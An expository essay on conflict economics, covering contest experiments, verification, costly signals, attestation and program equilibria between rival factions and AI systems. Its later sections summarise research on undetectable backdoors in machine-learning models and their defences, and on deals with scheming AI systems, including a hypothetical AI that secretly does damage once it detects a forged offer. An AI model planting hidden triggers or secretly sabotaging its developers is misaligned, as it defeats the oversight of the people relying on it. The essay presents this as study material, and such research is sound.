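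In this model, the poorer faction can end up with as much as the richer one, a result Hirshleifer called the paradox of power. Suppose A starts with 70 units and B with 30. Each still puts 25 into arms, and each ends up with 25, which is 45 less than A could have produced in safety and 5 less than B could have. B fights because it has so few resources that it would gain less by using them all for production. As before, half of the possible output is lost, but the richer faction bears almost all of the loss and therefore has much more to gain from a settlement.

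In *Cooperation, Conflict, and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992), Skaperdas showed that rivals without enforceable property may not arm at all, even if they meet only once. Suppose two unarmed factions, A and B, share an output of 100 equally. If A turns one unit of production into arms, it gives up half a unit of goods, so it gains only if the arms raise its share by more than half a percentage point. If they raise it by less, both factions stay unarmed without any promise. But if the factions divide output in strict proportion to arms, a faction that is the only one armed takes everything, and peace without commitment is impossible.

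### What people do in contest experiments

Sheremeta collected 30 laboratory studies of Tullock's contest with r = 1 and identical players. Typically, experimenters give each participant money, participants choose how much of it to bid, and a draw weighted by the bids picks the winner. In 28 of the studies, participants spent significantly more than the equilibrium prediction. The median excess was 72 per cent.

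The 72 per cent figure compares spending with the predicted amount, which is less than the prize is worth. With two rivals, the prediction is half the value of the prize, so spending 72 per cent more than predicted comes to 86 per cent of that value. With four rivals, the prediction is 75 per cent, and the same overspending brings the total to 129 per cent. Duffy and colleagues calculate that participants in the surveyed experiments spent on average about 15.5 per cent more than the prize was worth.

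In the earliest of these experiments, Millner and Pratt (1989) had pairs compete for $8. Theory predicted that each would spend $2, and they spent $2.24. Millner and Pratt also ran a version with r = 3 and compared the results with the formula's prediction of 150 per cent, which Baye and colleagues later showed to be wrong. Lim and colleagues (2012) varied the number of rivals and found that nine players together spent nearly three times the value of the prize.

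The totals below are percentages of the prize, calculated from average individual spending.

| Experiment | Players | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millner and Pratt, r = 1 | 2 | 50 | 56 |
| Millner and Pratt, r = 3 | 2 | about 100 | 84 |
| Lim and colleagues | 2 | 50 | 65 |
| Lim and colleagues | 4 | 75 | 121 |
| Lim and colleagues | 9 | 89 | 293 |
| Sheremeta, budget half the prize | 4 | 75 | 98 |
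| Sheremeta, budget a third of the prize | 4 | 75 | 70 |

Confusion explains part of the overspending. In Sheremeta's own experiment, the prize was 120 and the equilibrium bid was 22.5. Participants with a budget of 60 bid 29.3 on average, and those with a budget of 40 bid 21.0, close to the 30 and 20 they would have averaged by picking amounts at random. Some participants also seem to enjoy winning. When Sheremeta asked people to bid for a prize of zero, more than 40 per cent bid something, and they tended to bid more for real prizes too.

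*Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) is a newer analysis of the same 30 studies, so it is not independent confirmation. It found that each additional player raised the excess over the prediction by about 21 percentage points. The excess was about 45 points higher in contests played once than in repeated contests against changing opponents, which suggests that experience reduces it. The excess rose with budget size up to a point, then fell. The analysis had only 39 data points from five Western countries and could not weight the studies by sample size. Chowdhury and Marini acknowledge that their method falls short of best practice for a meta-analysis.

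Duffy and colleagues tested what happens when survival depends on relative success. They recruited 336 students for 24 online sessions in which four people at a time competed repeatedly for shares of a prize of 100. After each round, a newcomer had a one in ten chance of replacing one of the four. In half the sessions the newcomer replaced whoever had earned least in that round, and in the other half someone chosen at random.

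A player interested only in earnings should have spent 18.75, and one interested only in survival should have spent 25. Participants under pressure to survive spent 25.4 on average, which brought their total spending to just over the value of the prize. Participants who were replaced at random had no survival reason to spend more than 18.75, but they spent 27.5 on average, or 110 per cent of the prize in total. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only after the first three replacements. Pressure to survive therefore led participants to spend roughly the whole prize, as theory predicts, but they still wasted less than participants without that pressure.

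These experiments give better evidence about what increases waste than about how much a state or firm would waste. The stakes are small, and participants usually bid with money the experimenter gave them. Participants in Price and Sheremeta (2012) spent less when they had to earn the money first. But *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that most of the theory's predictions about the direction of effects hold despite the overspending, including the prediction that weaker contestants become discouraged.

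### Why rivals don't simply pay to avoid the contest

If a contest would consume most of the prize, its participants have a strong reason to find an alternative. This argument follows the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can bargain and enforce agreements without cost will reach an efficient result. In practice, bargaining and enforcement do have costs, and they are worthwhile only if those costs are less than the waste they prevent.

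Two equal rivals in a contest for 100 with r = 1 expect 25 each, while a binding even split would give them 50 each. Together they should be willing to pay up to 50 for whatever makes the split binding, such as inspectors or an outside guarantor. In an all-pay auction the limit is 100. If inspections make the deal hold only 60 per cent of the time, and the rivals otherwise return to the same contest, these limits drop to 30 and 60. For the unequal rivals who value the prize at 1 and 0.5, a binding deal is worth up to 0.5, because it saves the 0.375 they would have spent and ensures that the prize goes to A, who values it more.

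The reply has some support. Greater losses from fighting widen the bargaining range, and in Powell's model they also allow peace to survive larger shifts in power. In experiments that Sheremeta describes, one player could offer another a side payment to avoid a contest, and participants learned to avoid the contest even when no contract backed the payment. In others, pairs often settled by tossing a coin, although the result was not binding. The reply is most convincing when there are few rivals, they can settle before they have spent much, and checking the deal takes far fewer resources than the contest would.

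Sometimes verification costs more than it saves. If two rivals would waste 10 a year on competing and inspections would cost 12, they are better off without the inspections, and their failure to agree is not a mistake. Inspections may also do harm that doesn't appear in any budget, since what inspectors learn about a faction's forces can help its rival defeat them. Verification also saves less the later it starts. If the rivals would spend 50 in all and have already spent 40, it can save at most 10.

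A deal may also fail because too much of the cost of verifying it falls on one rival. Suppose a deal would save rivals A and B 25 each, but verifying it would cost A 30 and B 10. Together they would gain 10, but A would lose 5, so it would refuse unless B paid it more than 5. If B is to pay later, A must trust B to keep its promise, which is another commitment problem.

Free entry pushes the waste from competition towards the full value of the prize, and it also makes that waste harder to avoid through a deal. If the holder of a prize worth 100 pays every challenger 5 to stay away, payments to twenty challengers use up its full value. Those payments are transfers, but people will spend up to 5 each to become credible challengers, and that spending is wasted. A pact among existing rivals also has to cover potential entrants, and each additional party adds to the work of checking compliance.

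Verification is more valuable in decisive contests, but it also has to be more accurate. Suppose two rivals for a prize of 100 agree to spend no more than 5 each. With r = 1, a rival that secretly spends 6 raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 55 per cent and gains 3.5 after paying for the extra unit. It would gain the most, about 15, by spending about 17, but that would be much easier to detect. In an all-pay auction, secretly spending 6 wins the whole prize and gains the rival 49, so an inspector has to catch even a one-unit violation that could be overlooked when r = 1.

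## What can a faction prove about itself, and what can it not?

A rival may want to know what a faction can do, what it wants and how much it would lose in a fight, how it makes decisions, and how it will behave later. Each is harder to prove than the one before.

### Capabilities

A faction can usually prove that it has a capability by using it in front of its rival. Proving that it lacks one is much harder. Inspectors who count ten missiles know that there are at least ten, but more could be hidden. A rival that wants reassurance needs an upper limit on the faction's strength, and demonstrations set only a lower limit.

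If a faction can prove its strength, its rival can draw conclusions from its silence. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces this argument, which economists call unravelling, to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Suppose B's strength is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and A concedes an amount equal to the strength it expects B to have. B can prove its strength or say nothing, but it cannot fake the proof.

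1. If B stayed silent whatever its strength, A would concede the average, 3. A B with a strength of 5 does better to prove it.
2. A then knows that a silent B has a strength of 4 or less, so it concedes 2.5. B now gains by proving a strength of 4.
3. Silence now implies a strength of 3 or less, and A concedes 2. B gains by proving a strength of 3.
4. Only strengths of 1 and 2 remain, with an average of 1.5, so B also proves a strength of 2. If B is still silent, A knows that its strength is 1.

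A learns B's strength in every case, even though nobody forces B to reveal it. But the argument assumes that B loses nothing by proving its strength and that A knows B can prove it. If B loses 1.2 by proving its strength, the steps stop early. A concedes 2 to a silent B, but a B with a strength of 3 would keep only 1.8 after proving it, so it stays silent. If instead there is an even chance that B has no means of proof, A concedes about 2.6 to a silent B, and A can't tell a silent B with a strength of 1 or 2 from one that has no means of proof.

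### When proof exposes a weakness

Unravelling can also fail when a faction cannot prove its strength without revealing something else. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, a country can prove its strength only by admitting inspectors, who would also find its weak point.

Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 1, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. B would win with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak, and A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is weak. A can offer B 0.6, which B would accept in either case, or 0.2, which only a weak B would accept. The low offer gives A 0.68 on average and the high one 0.4, so A offers 0.2, and B fights if it is strong.

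B's weak point is in one of two places. If A made a surprise strike on the right place, A would gain 0.05 and B would lose 0.15, but A would lose 0.1 by striking the wrong one, so it will not strike on a guess. If a strong B admits inspectors, A raises its offer to 0.6 but also learns where the weak point is and strikes it, which leaves B with 0.45. B can expect 0.6 from war, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights. Both would be 0.1 better off than in war if they divided the territory peacefully, with 0.7 for B and 0.3 for A.

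B could safely admit the inspectors if A had already bound itself not to misuse what they found. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each party submits a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other party's device before revealing or doing anything. B's device admits the inspectors only if A's device will leave the weak point alone and give B 0.7 if B proves strong and 0.2 if B proves weak. A's device will do so only if B's device admits the inspectors. If one party submits a different device, the other party's device reveals nothing and keeps the first party's payoff as low as possible. A has a reason to take part because it expects 0.70 from this arrangement instead of 0.68.

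DiGiovanni and Clifton proved that such devices can support any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as each party gets at least what it could secure against that punishment. An outcome is efficient if no party could gain without another losing. This result avoids the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite found for bargainers who can only report their private information. A weak B would like to claim that it is strong, but A gives B better terms only if B proves its strength.

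The result depends on the strong assumptions that the parties cannot fake their disclosures or escape their commitment devices, start with the same beliefs about the odds, and can observe the same random signal. Even then, they might settle on a worse equilibrium. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current human institution or AI system has the transparency and power to commit that their model requires.

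### When the power to reveal does harm

A party that cannot commit to staying silent may be better off with no way to prove anything about itself. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) show this in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* with a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak and an attacker who does not know which. Each cell gives the defender's payoff, then the attacker's.

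| | Strong defender | Weak defender |
|---|---|---|
| **Major attack** | 0, −2 | −10, 3 |
| **Minor attack** | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **No attack** | 3, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without further information, the attacker expects 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor one and 1 from not attacking, so it chooses the minor attack. The defender then gets 2 whether it is strong or weak.

Now suppose an AI shares the defender's aims, knows whether the defender is strong or weak, and can publish proof. If the defender is strong, the AI publishes the proof, the attacker stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker therefore takes silence to mean the defender is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10. The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The attacker gains only 1 on average, so their combined average payoff falls by 4.5.

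The defender would do better if it could bind the AI to silence before anyone knew whether the defender was strong. Once the defender turns out to be strong, staying silent lowers its payoff by 1, so a mere promise of silence is not credible. The same reasoning applies to a defender that knows its own type and publishes the proof itself.

### Costs and aims

An inspector can count a government's missiles but cannot directly observe its aims or its willingness to bear losses. A rival has to infer these from what economists call costly signals, which are actions that a bluffer would be unwilling to copy.

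Suppose B is either peaceful or planning to invade A, and it offers to scrap the equipment its army would need to cross a river. A peaceful B would lose 2 by doing this, because the equipment has some civilian use. An invader would lose 10, because it would have to give up its plan. If A's trust is worth 5 to a peaceful B and 8 to an invader, only a peaceful B would scrap the equipment. So if B scraps it, A can conclude that B is peaceful.

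But if A would respond by withdrawing its own troops, an invader might gain 12 from A's trust. The invader would then scrap the equipment too, and A would learn nothing. A signal separates the two only if an honest faction gains more from being believed than it loses by sending the signal, while an impostor would lose more than it gains. Signals are therefore hardest to send when an impostor would gain most from deception. Even a successful signal wastes something, here the 2 that a peaceful B gives up, and it reveals only what B wants now.

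### The program now running

Governments have no source code for a rival to read, but an AI system runs a program, and three technical tools can help its owner prove something about it.

To make a cryptographic commitment, B mixes a file with a random number, computes a short fingerprint of the result and publishes the fingerprint. A cannot work out the file from the fingerprint, and B cannot later produce a different file that matches it. When B reveals the file and the random number, A can confirm that B fixed the file's contents before publishing the fingerprint. This falls short of the kind of commitment rivals need, because the file may contain a false statement and nothing forces B to follow a plan described in it.

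A zero-knowledge proof lets B convince A that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. B could prove that its sealed program would accept a particular offer, or that a sealed list contains fewer than 100 missiles. A would still not know whether B uses that program or whether the list is complete.

Attestation is evidence, usually from trusted hardware, that a particular program is running on a particular machine. The hardware isolates the program from the rest of the machine in a trusted execution environment, and the chip signs a statement that identifies the program. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, explain that such hardware should keep outsiders from reading the program's data or altering the program as it runs, but they cite attacks that extracted secrets by measuring timing and patterns of memory use. A also has to trust the manufacturer, because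 anyone who obtained its signing keys could forge attestations.

At best, these tools can prove that a certain program ran on a certain input, but not where the input came from. If a program keeps the peace unless satellite pictures show an attack, anyone who can feed it doctored pictures can start a war without changing its code.

### Is the copy genuine?

Clifton hoped that AI systems could reassure rivals by letting them inspect copies. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a party would also have to show that the code it has shared governs its behaviour. Suppose B gives A a file and claims that it contains B's entire program. However long A studies the file, it cannot tell whether B is running something else. A could put new questions to both B and the copy, but matching answers would show only that B can run the file. B could run the file during the test and another program when deciding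 whether to attack.

B could instead let A read the program directly from the machine they are communicating through. A more powerful version of B might still be running elsewhere, or sitting offline until some event triggered it. If both sides trusted a third party, B could move to that party's server, but A would still know only about that server. Letting A read the code is also risky for B, since A may copy it or find private information in it.

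For some deals, A does not need to know how many copies of B there are. If B puts money in an account from which only an attested program can release it, B's other copies cannot stop the payment, so A has to check only the program and the lock on the account. The same approach is less useful for an army, because another copy of B could order the troops to move regardless of what the attested program had promised.

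### Future conduct

A faction cannot prove what it will choose later, only present facts that limit its choices, such as a lock on an account. A faction that runs on software could reveal the program that will make its future decisions, but this would not prove what it will choose either. Its owner could replace the program after the inspection, and even an unchanged program may behave unexpectedly in untested situations.

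A program may also behave unexpectedly because someone built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that changes its behaviour when it receives a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company can build in a backdoor and sell its secret to applicants, who change a few digits in their applications and always get their loans.

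Goldwasser and colleagues proved that if the bank can only give the model inputs and look at its answers, the company can plant a backdoor in any model without being detected. The bank will not find even one input on which the model answers differently from a clean version. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any computer to solve in a reasonable time. The signal that triggers the backdoor works like a digital signature, which a program can recognise but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

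The other result covers a bank that can also read the training data and the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers. Even then, the backdoor remains undetectable in some simple types of network. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses, so an inspector who checks the training must also check those numbers or supply them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that this is enough only if the company merely provides computing power. It is much harder to check a company that also designs the training, as a rival faction would for its own AI.

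Researchers disagree about how far the problem extends. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, report similar backdoors in modern image-recognition networks but only conjecture that these are undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) claims stronger guarantees.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except for a few sums that someone has secretly corrupted. To find x + y, a user can pick a random number u, ask the program for x + u and y − u, and then ask it to add the two answers. The user repeats this with other values of u and takes the most common result. Whoever planted the errors cannot predict which sums the user will ask for. But the defence requires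 the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, as they do in arithmetic, and nobody knows of such a pattern for decisions about whether to keep a treaty.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that, when computing power is limited, defending against backdoors with randomly chosen triggers is easier than learning the underlying function from scratch, but defense is impossible if the possible programs are rich enough for their workings to be hidden.

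*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. For the backdoor to work, training has to teach the model which inputs should trigger it. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and recover the same rule. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, so the result does not help anyone detect whether a backdoor exists. It also does not limit a rival that trains its own AI, because that rival can also tamper with the random numbers or the weights.

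A more direct check would be to read a model's aims from its weights. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that a network's commitments may be only implicit in its weights, and say it is unclear whether separately trained AI systems could understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinated. The 2022 result also implies that, for some networks, no practical way of reading the weights can rule out a hidden rule. But it concerns simple classifiers, and does not show that anyone has hidden an aim this way in a large language model.

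### Showing a secret and taking it back

Proving something to a rival can be dangerous because the rival keeps whatever information the proof reveals. An inventor who proves an idea's worth by explaining it may have nothing left to sell, a problem that economists associate with Kenneth Arrow. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose that the inventor and an investor send AI agents to bargain inside a trusted execution environment, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea. The system releases the idea and the payment together if the agents agree on a price, and deletes everything if they don't.

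Suppose the idea is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. If the inventor is too afraid to reveal it, the inventor gets 40 and the investor gets nothing. In the model, the agents split the gain of 60 equally, so the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30.

The hardware may still leak. Stephenson and colleagues would therefore divide the secret among several hardware providers, so that several would have to collude to steal it. The secret is safe as long as the providers' expected gain from stealing it is no more than their expected penalty. The researchers argue that this could protect quite valuable ideas, and that an inventor with a more valuable one should reveal only part of it. Rivals with the most at stake would often have secrets too valuable to protect this way, because a penalty that deters the theft of a product design may not deter the theft of a secret that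 decides a war.

Schlegel and Sun treat deletion as one use of a more general ability to commit to forgetting. Game theorists usually assume that players remember everything they have seen, but a program could agree to run where the hardware will erase its memory. In one of their examples, a spy wants to sell a list of names. The buyer will not pay before checking the list, and has no need to pay once it knows the names. If the buyer can check the list and then forget it, it still has a reason to pay. Forgetting could also speed up ordinary bargaining. A party that will not remember earlier offers cannot use them to build a reputation for toughness, so it has less reason to hold out. None of this works if the program has kept a hidden copy of its memory.

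AI agents would also have to respond sensibly to evidence that their surroundings are secure. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models play an inventor's agent and scored how much each revealed, from 0 to 1. The models averaged 0.303 when told that there was no secure environment and 0.445 when told that there was one. The average rose only slightly, to 0.468, when an attestation check also passed, and fell to 0.091 when the check failed.

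All ten models revealed less after a failed check. After a successful one, seven revealed more and three revealed less, with GPT-4o's score falling by 0.531. A deal requires reassurance, but the models did not respond consistently to the reassurance of a successful check. The scores measure trust only indirectly, since a model might reveal less for other reasons.

### When an honest offer looks like a fake one

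Bottazzi and Park ran no secure environment, and their tool simply returned "true" or "false". The models that revealed more after a successful check were responding to a fake check that they could not distinguish from a real one. Game theorists call a situation like this pooling, where honest and dishonest parties send the same signal, so the recipient cannot tell them apart.

The 2025 post *Strategy stealing argument against AI dealmaking* applies this problem to offers that people might make to an AI. An AI company suspects that its model has aims of its own but wants it to do useful work. One employee suggests a contract that would give the model shares in the company if judges decide in ten years that it followed its instructions. A colleague proposes showing it forged documents instead, because the company controls what the model sees. The argument has four premises:

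1. For every honest deal, there is a fake that the AI cannot distinguish from it.
2. The AI therefore behaves the same way whether the deal is honest or fake.
3. The fake costs the company less.
4. If the fake produces the same behaviour at a lower cost, the company should choose it.

The company should therefore never make an honest offer. An AI that understands this will not believe any offer, so fake offers will not work either.

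Suppose that if the AI cooperates, the company gains 30 and the AI loses 4. Delivering the promised reward takes 10 from the company and gives 10 to the AI, while faking it takes only 1 from the company. An honest deal would leave the company with 20 and the AI with 6. A successful fake would leave the company with 29 and the AI with −4. The AI will cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the offer is honest is above 40 per cent. If it is sure that the company would choose the fake, it refuses, and the two lose the 26 they could have gained together. Refusal may also lead to further harm, because an AI with no cooperative options is left with the uncooperative one, as the law professor Peter Salib told the news site Transformer for *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*.

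Readers of the post challenged the premise that the AI could not detect a fake. Forgers make mistakes, and one reader thought a single odd word had been enough to make a test scenario look suspicious to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The AI could also ask for evidence that is hard to forge. For example, it could ask for the deal to be brokered by a particular outsider whose writing style it knows. Removing every clue might be harder for the company than keeping its promise.

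An honest deal can be the company's better option even if the AI would usually miss a fake. Suppose the reward costs the company 10, and an AI that detects a fake stops cooperating and secretly does 40 worth of damage. The company then does better with an honest deal if the AI would detect a fake more than about 13 per cent of the time. If the reward cost 25, that threshold would rise to about 34 per cent, so larger promises need better evidence. An AI that could contact the outside world freely could check more, but would be harder to monitor.

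These replies weaken the argument, but they don't make every honest offer believable. A suspicious AI may also mistake a real offer for a fake. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which discusses deals with AI systems that secretly work against their developers, says such deals are most useful when the AI already has some basic trust that people are not telling elaborate lies.

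Another reply is that the company has to consider more than one deal. Other people and later AI systems may find out that it cheated, while a record of kept promises would make its future offers more credible. The reader who suggested building such a record also pointed out that the early deals would probably be small and that there might be few chances to make large ones. A company that had honoured fifty small deals could still gain by breaking a large final one.

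## Can rivals trust each other by simulating one another's decisions?

B cannot prove what it will choose later, but if B runs on software, A might get a copy of its program and run it to find out. B's choice may depend on what B expects from A, though, so a faithful simulation of B has to contain a simulation of A, which contains another simulation of B, and so on. Game theorists study this problem with program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting.

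Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds run by AI systems, each with $10,000 left to give. Each fund values a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both clean streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both fight global warming, each gets 40,000, because each also values what the other gives. If one cleans its streets while the other fights global warming, the first gets 50,000 and the second 20,000. Subtracting 20,000 from each figure and dividing by 10,000 gives payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same as in the prisoner's dilemma between two factions that can arm.

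### Matching source code

Suppose each fund publishes the program that will make its donation. The simplest cooperative program compares the other program with itself, cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both funds submit it, each gets 2. If one fund submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first fund gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. The program is therefore a conditional commitment that needs no outside enforcer. McAfee described it in 1984. Tennenholtz rediscovered it in 2004 and used the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs from which neither side gains by switching.

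Tennenholtz also proved that matching programs can support any outcome, even a lopsided one, that gives each player at least what it could secure if the other punished it. Suppose A cooperates 60 per cent of the time and B always does. A gets 2.4 on average and B gets 1.2, and B accepts this because any other program would leave it with 1 at most. Rivals that can read each other's code therefore still have to choose among many possible deals.

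The matching program is also very brittle. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches cooperation between AI systems, said in *49*, an episode of the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2026), that one extra space would break it. Writing "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" would also break it, even though that means the same thing. Two players who can talk beforehand might agree on the exact text, but two developers who build large systems separately, for different purposes, almost certainly won't end up with identical code.

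### Proving that a rival will cooperate

A sturdier program bases its choice on what its rival will do, however the rival's code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced one that searches for a mathematical proof that its rival will cooperate with it. The program cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

When two copies of this program meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like a circle with no way in. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, provides one. It concerns any statement P for which a proof system can show that "if P has a proof, then P is true". In that case, according to the theorem, the system can prove P itself. The argument for cooperation goes as follows:

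1. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. If P has a proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true.
3. The proof system can verify step 2 by reading the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

A real program can't search forever, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if each program checks all proofs up to a large enough length, even if the two programs' limits differ. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no rival can trick the program into cooperating while the rival defects.

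The outcome depends on what the program tries to prove. Suppose a program defects if it finds a proof that its rival will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of it defect against each other, because Löb's theorem makes the prediction of defection self-fulfilling. This happens even though the program looks more generous than a cautious one that cooperates only if it finds a proof that its rival will cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that when these two programs meet, the cautious one defects and the generous-looking one cooperates, however long they are allowed to search.

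These results depend on being able to prove things about the programs involved. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that this may be difficult or impossible for large neural networks, which is what rival AI systems would most likely be.

### Running the rival instead

Anyone can run a rival's program without understanding it, so a simple approach is to simulate the rival and copy its move. If rivals A and B both do this, A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on, so neither ever acts.

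*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) presents a simple repair, a program that cooperates immediately with some small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the rival's program playing against it and copies the rival's simulated move. This resembles tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

If two copies play each other, each level of simulation has a probability ε of being the last. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or about 1/ε when ε is small. At ε = 0.1 that is 9, and at ε = 0.01 it is 99. The chain can run longer than average, but it ends with probability 1. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent, the one above copies it, and so on up the chain, so both players cooperate.

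To see why cooperating pays, suppose A submits Oesterheld's program and B submits one that cooperates with probability q. A's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player's average payoff is 1, plus twice the probability that the other cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates itself. B's payoff is therefore

1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

B's expected payoff rises with q whenever ε is below 1/2. At ε = 0.1, B gets 1.2 by always defecting and 2 by always cooperating. A copy of A's program also gets 2, so two copies are in equilibrium.

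*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with proof-based programs. One such program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my rival will too". This is easy to prove when the rival is Oesterheld's program, because that program either cooperates at once or copies its rival's move.

One drawback is that Oesterheld's program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3 by defecting. Filan thought this rather sad. Oesterheld replied that exploiting such a program could be a mistake if its author had thought strategically. The author might have chosen at random between a program that always cooperates and one that first simulates how its opponent treats the first. The second program would then detect an opponent that exploits the first.

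### When the simulation is sometimes wrong

All of this assumes that A can reproduce B's choice exactly. A rival with only an approximate model of B will sometimes predict B's choice incorrectly. The calculations in this part are a worked illustration, not published results.

Suppose that each simulation independently returns the right move with probability a. If B always cooperates instead of always defecting, the probability that A's program cooperates rises by (1 − ε)(2a − 1). A's cooperation raises B's payoff by 2, and B's own cooperation lowers it by 1. B therefore gains from cooperating only if (1 − ε)(2a − 1) is above 1/2. This requires a to exceed 3/4 when ε is very small, and about 0.78 when ε = 0.1.

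An accuracy of 95 per cent passes that test easily. But two copies of the program still do badly, because a wrong reading at any level of the chain passes up to the top unless another error happens to reverse it. If x is the probability that each copy cooperates, then at ε = 0.1

x = 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.05 + 0.9x),

which gives x ≈ 0.76. Reducing ε makes this worse, since a longer chain leaves more room for errors. The payoffs below are what B gets on average against Oesterheld's program when a = 0.95.

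| ε | How often two copies cooperate | B submits a copy | B always cooperates | B always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55% | 1.55 | 1.90 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 76% | 1.76 | 1.91 | 1.29 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 1.91 | 1.93 | 1.67 |

In every row, B does better by always cooperating than by submitting a copy, because a program that always cooperates contains no further simulations and A's program has to read it correctly only once. The pair of copies is therefore no longer an equilibrium. B's switch would not lead to a stable arrangement either, because A could then get 3 by always defecting.

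A more forgiving program would do better. Suppose that at ε = 0.1 it still cooperates about 38 per cent of the time after simulating a defection. Two copies then cooperate about 94 per cent of the time and are in equilibrium again, but only because B now gets 1.94 whatever it does. B therefore has no reason to prefer cooperating to defecting, and if it always defects, A gets only about 0.53. So even a predictor that is right 19 times out of 20 gives rivals much weaker grounds for trust than an exact copy does.

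### When simulation costs something

Simulation also takes computing power, so a player will sometimes skip it. Suppose A can lend B some equipment. If B returns it, each gains 2. If B keeps it, A loses 4 and B gains 5. Without simulation, B would keep the equipment, so A doesn't lend it and both get nothing.

Now suppose A can give up 0.4 of its payoff to simulate B's choice exactly, and then lends only if the simulated B returns the equipment. B can't see whether A has run the simulation. A won't simulate every time, because B would then always return the equipment and A could safely lend without simulating. B won't always return it, because A sometimes lends without simulating. In the equilibrium with lending, A simulates 60 per cent of the time and otherwise lends blindly, and B returns the equipment 90 per cent of the time. A's expected payoff is 1.4 and B's is 2.

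B's rate of betrayal is the cost of simulation divided by 4, so lowering that cost makes B more honest but never perfectly honest. If the cost rises above about 1.33, A does better not to lend its equipment. Even when the cost is low, there is a second equilibrium with no lending. If A expects B always to keep the equipment, simulating B to confirm this only reduces A's payoff by 0.4.

The lender and the borrower both gain because doubt about B's conduct was the only obstacle to the loan. When B has information it wants to keep from A, simulation can hurt both. Suppose A values B's machine at 70. The machine is worth either 20 or 40 to B, with equal probability, and B learns which only after paying 5 to bring it to market. A makes a single offer, and B's program accepts any price at or above the machine's value to B.

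If A cannot simulate the program, it offers 40 and is certain to gain 30. An offer of 20 would gain 50, but B would accept it only half the time. B expects to gain 10 from the sale, or 5 after the cost of the trip. If A can simulate the program for free, it offers exactly B's lowest price. B would then lose the 5 it spent on the trip, so it stays at home, and A misses out on the gain of 30. A would like to promise not to run the simulation, but B has no reason to believe it. Both would be better off if the simulation cost more than 10, because A would then have no reason to run it.

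### More than two players

Oesterheld's program may never finish running when a third player joins, because it has to simulate both rivals, and each of those simulations can start two more. At ε = 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average, which leads to more than 350 at the tenth level.

Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. Suppose ε = 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first one below ε, so each program acts as if two rounds of a repeated game had already taken place. To work out the first round, it runs every program, including its own, on a list that starts at 0.04. Because that number is below ε, they all act without simulating anything. To work out the second round, it runs them on a list that starts at 0.35. It then chooses its own move based on both rounds. Because all the programs stop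 at the same number, the simulations can't multiply without limit.

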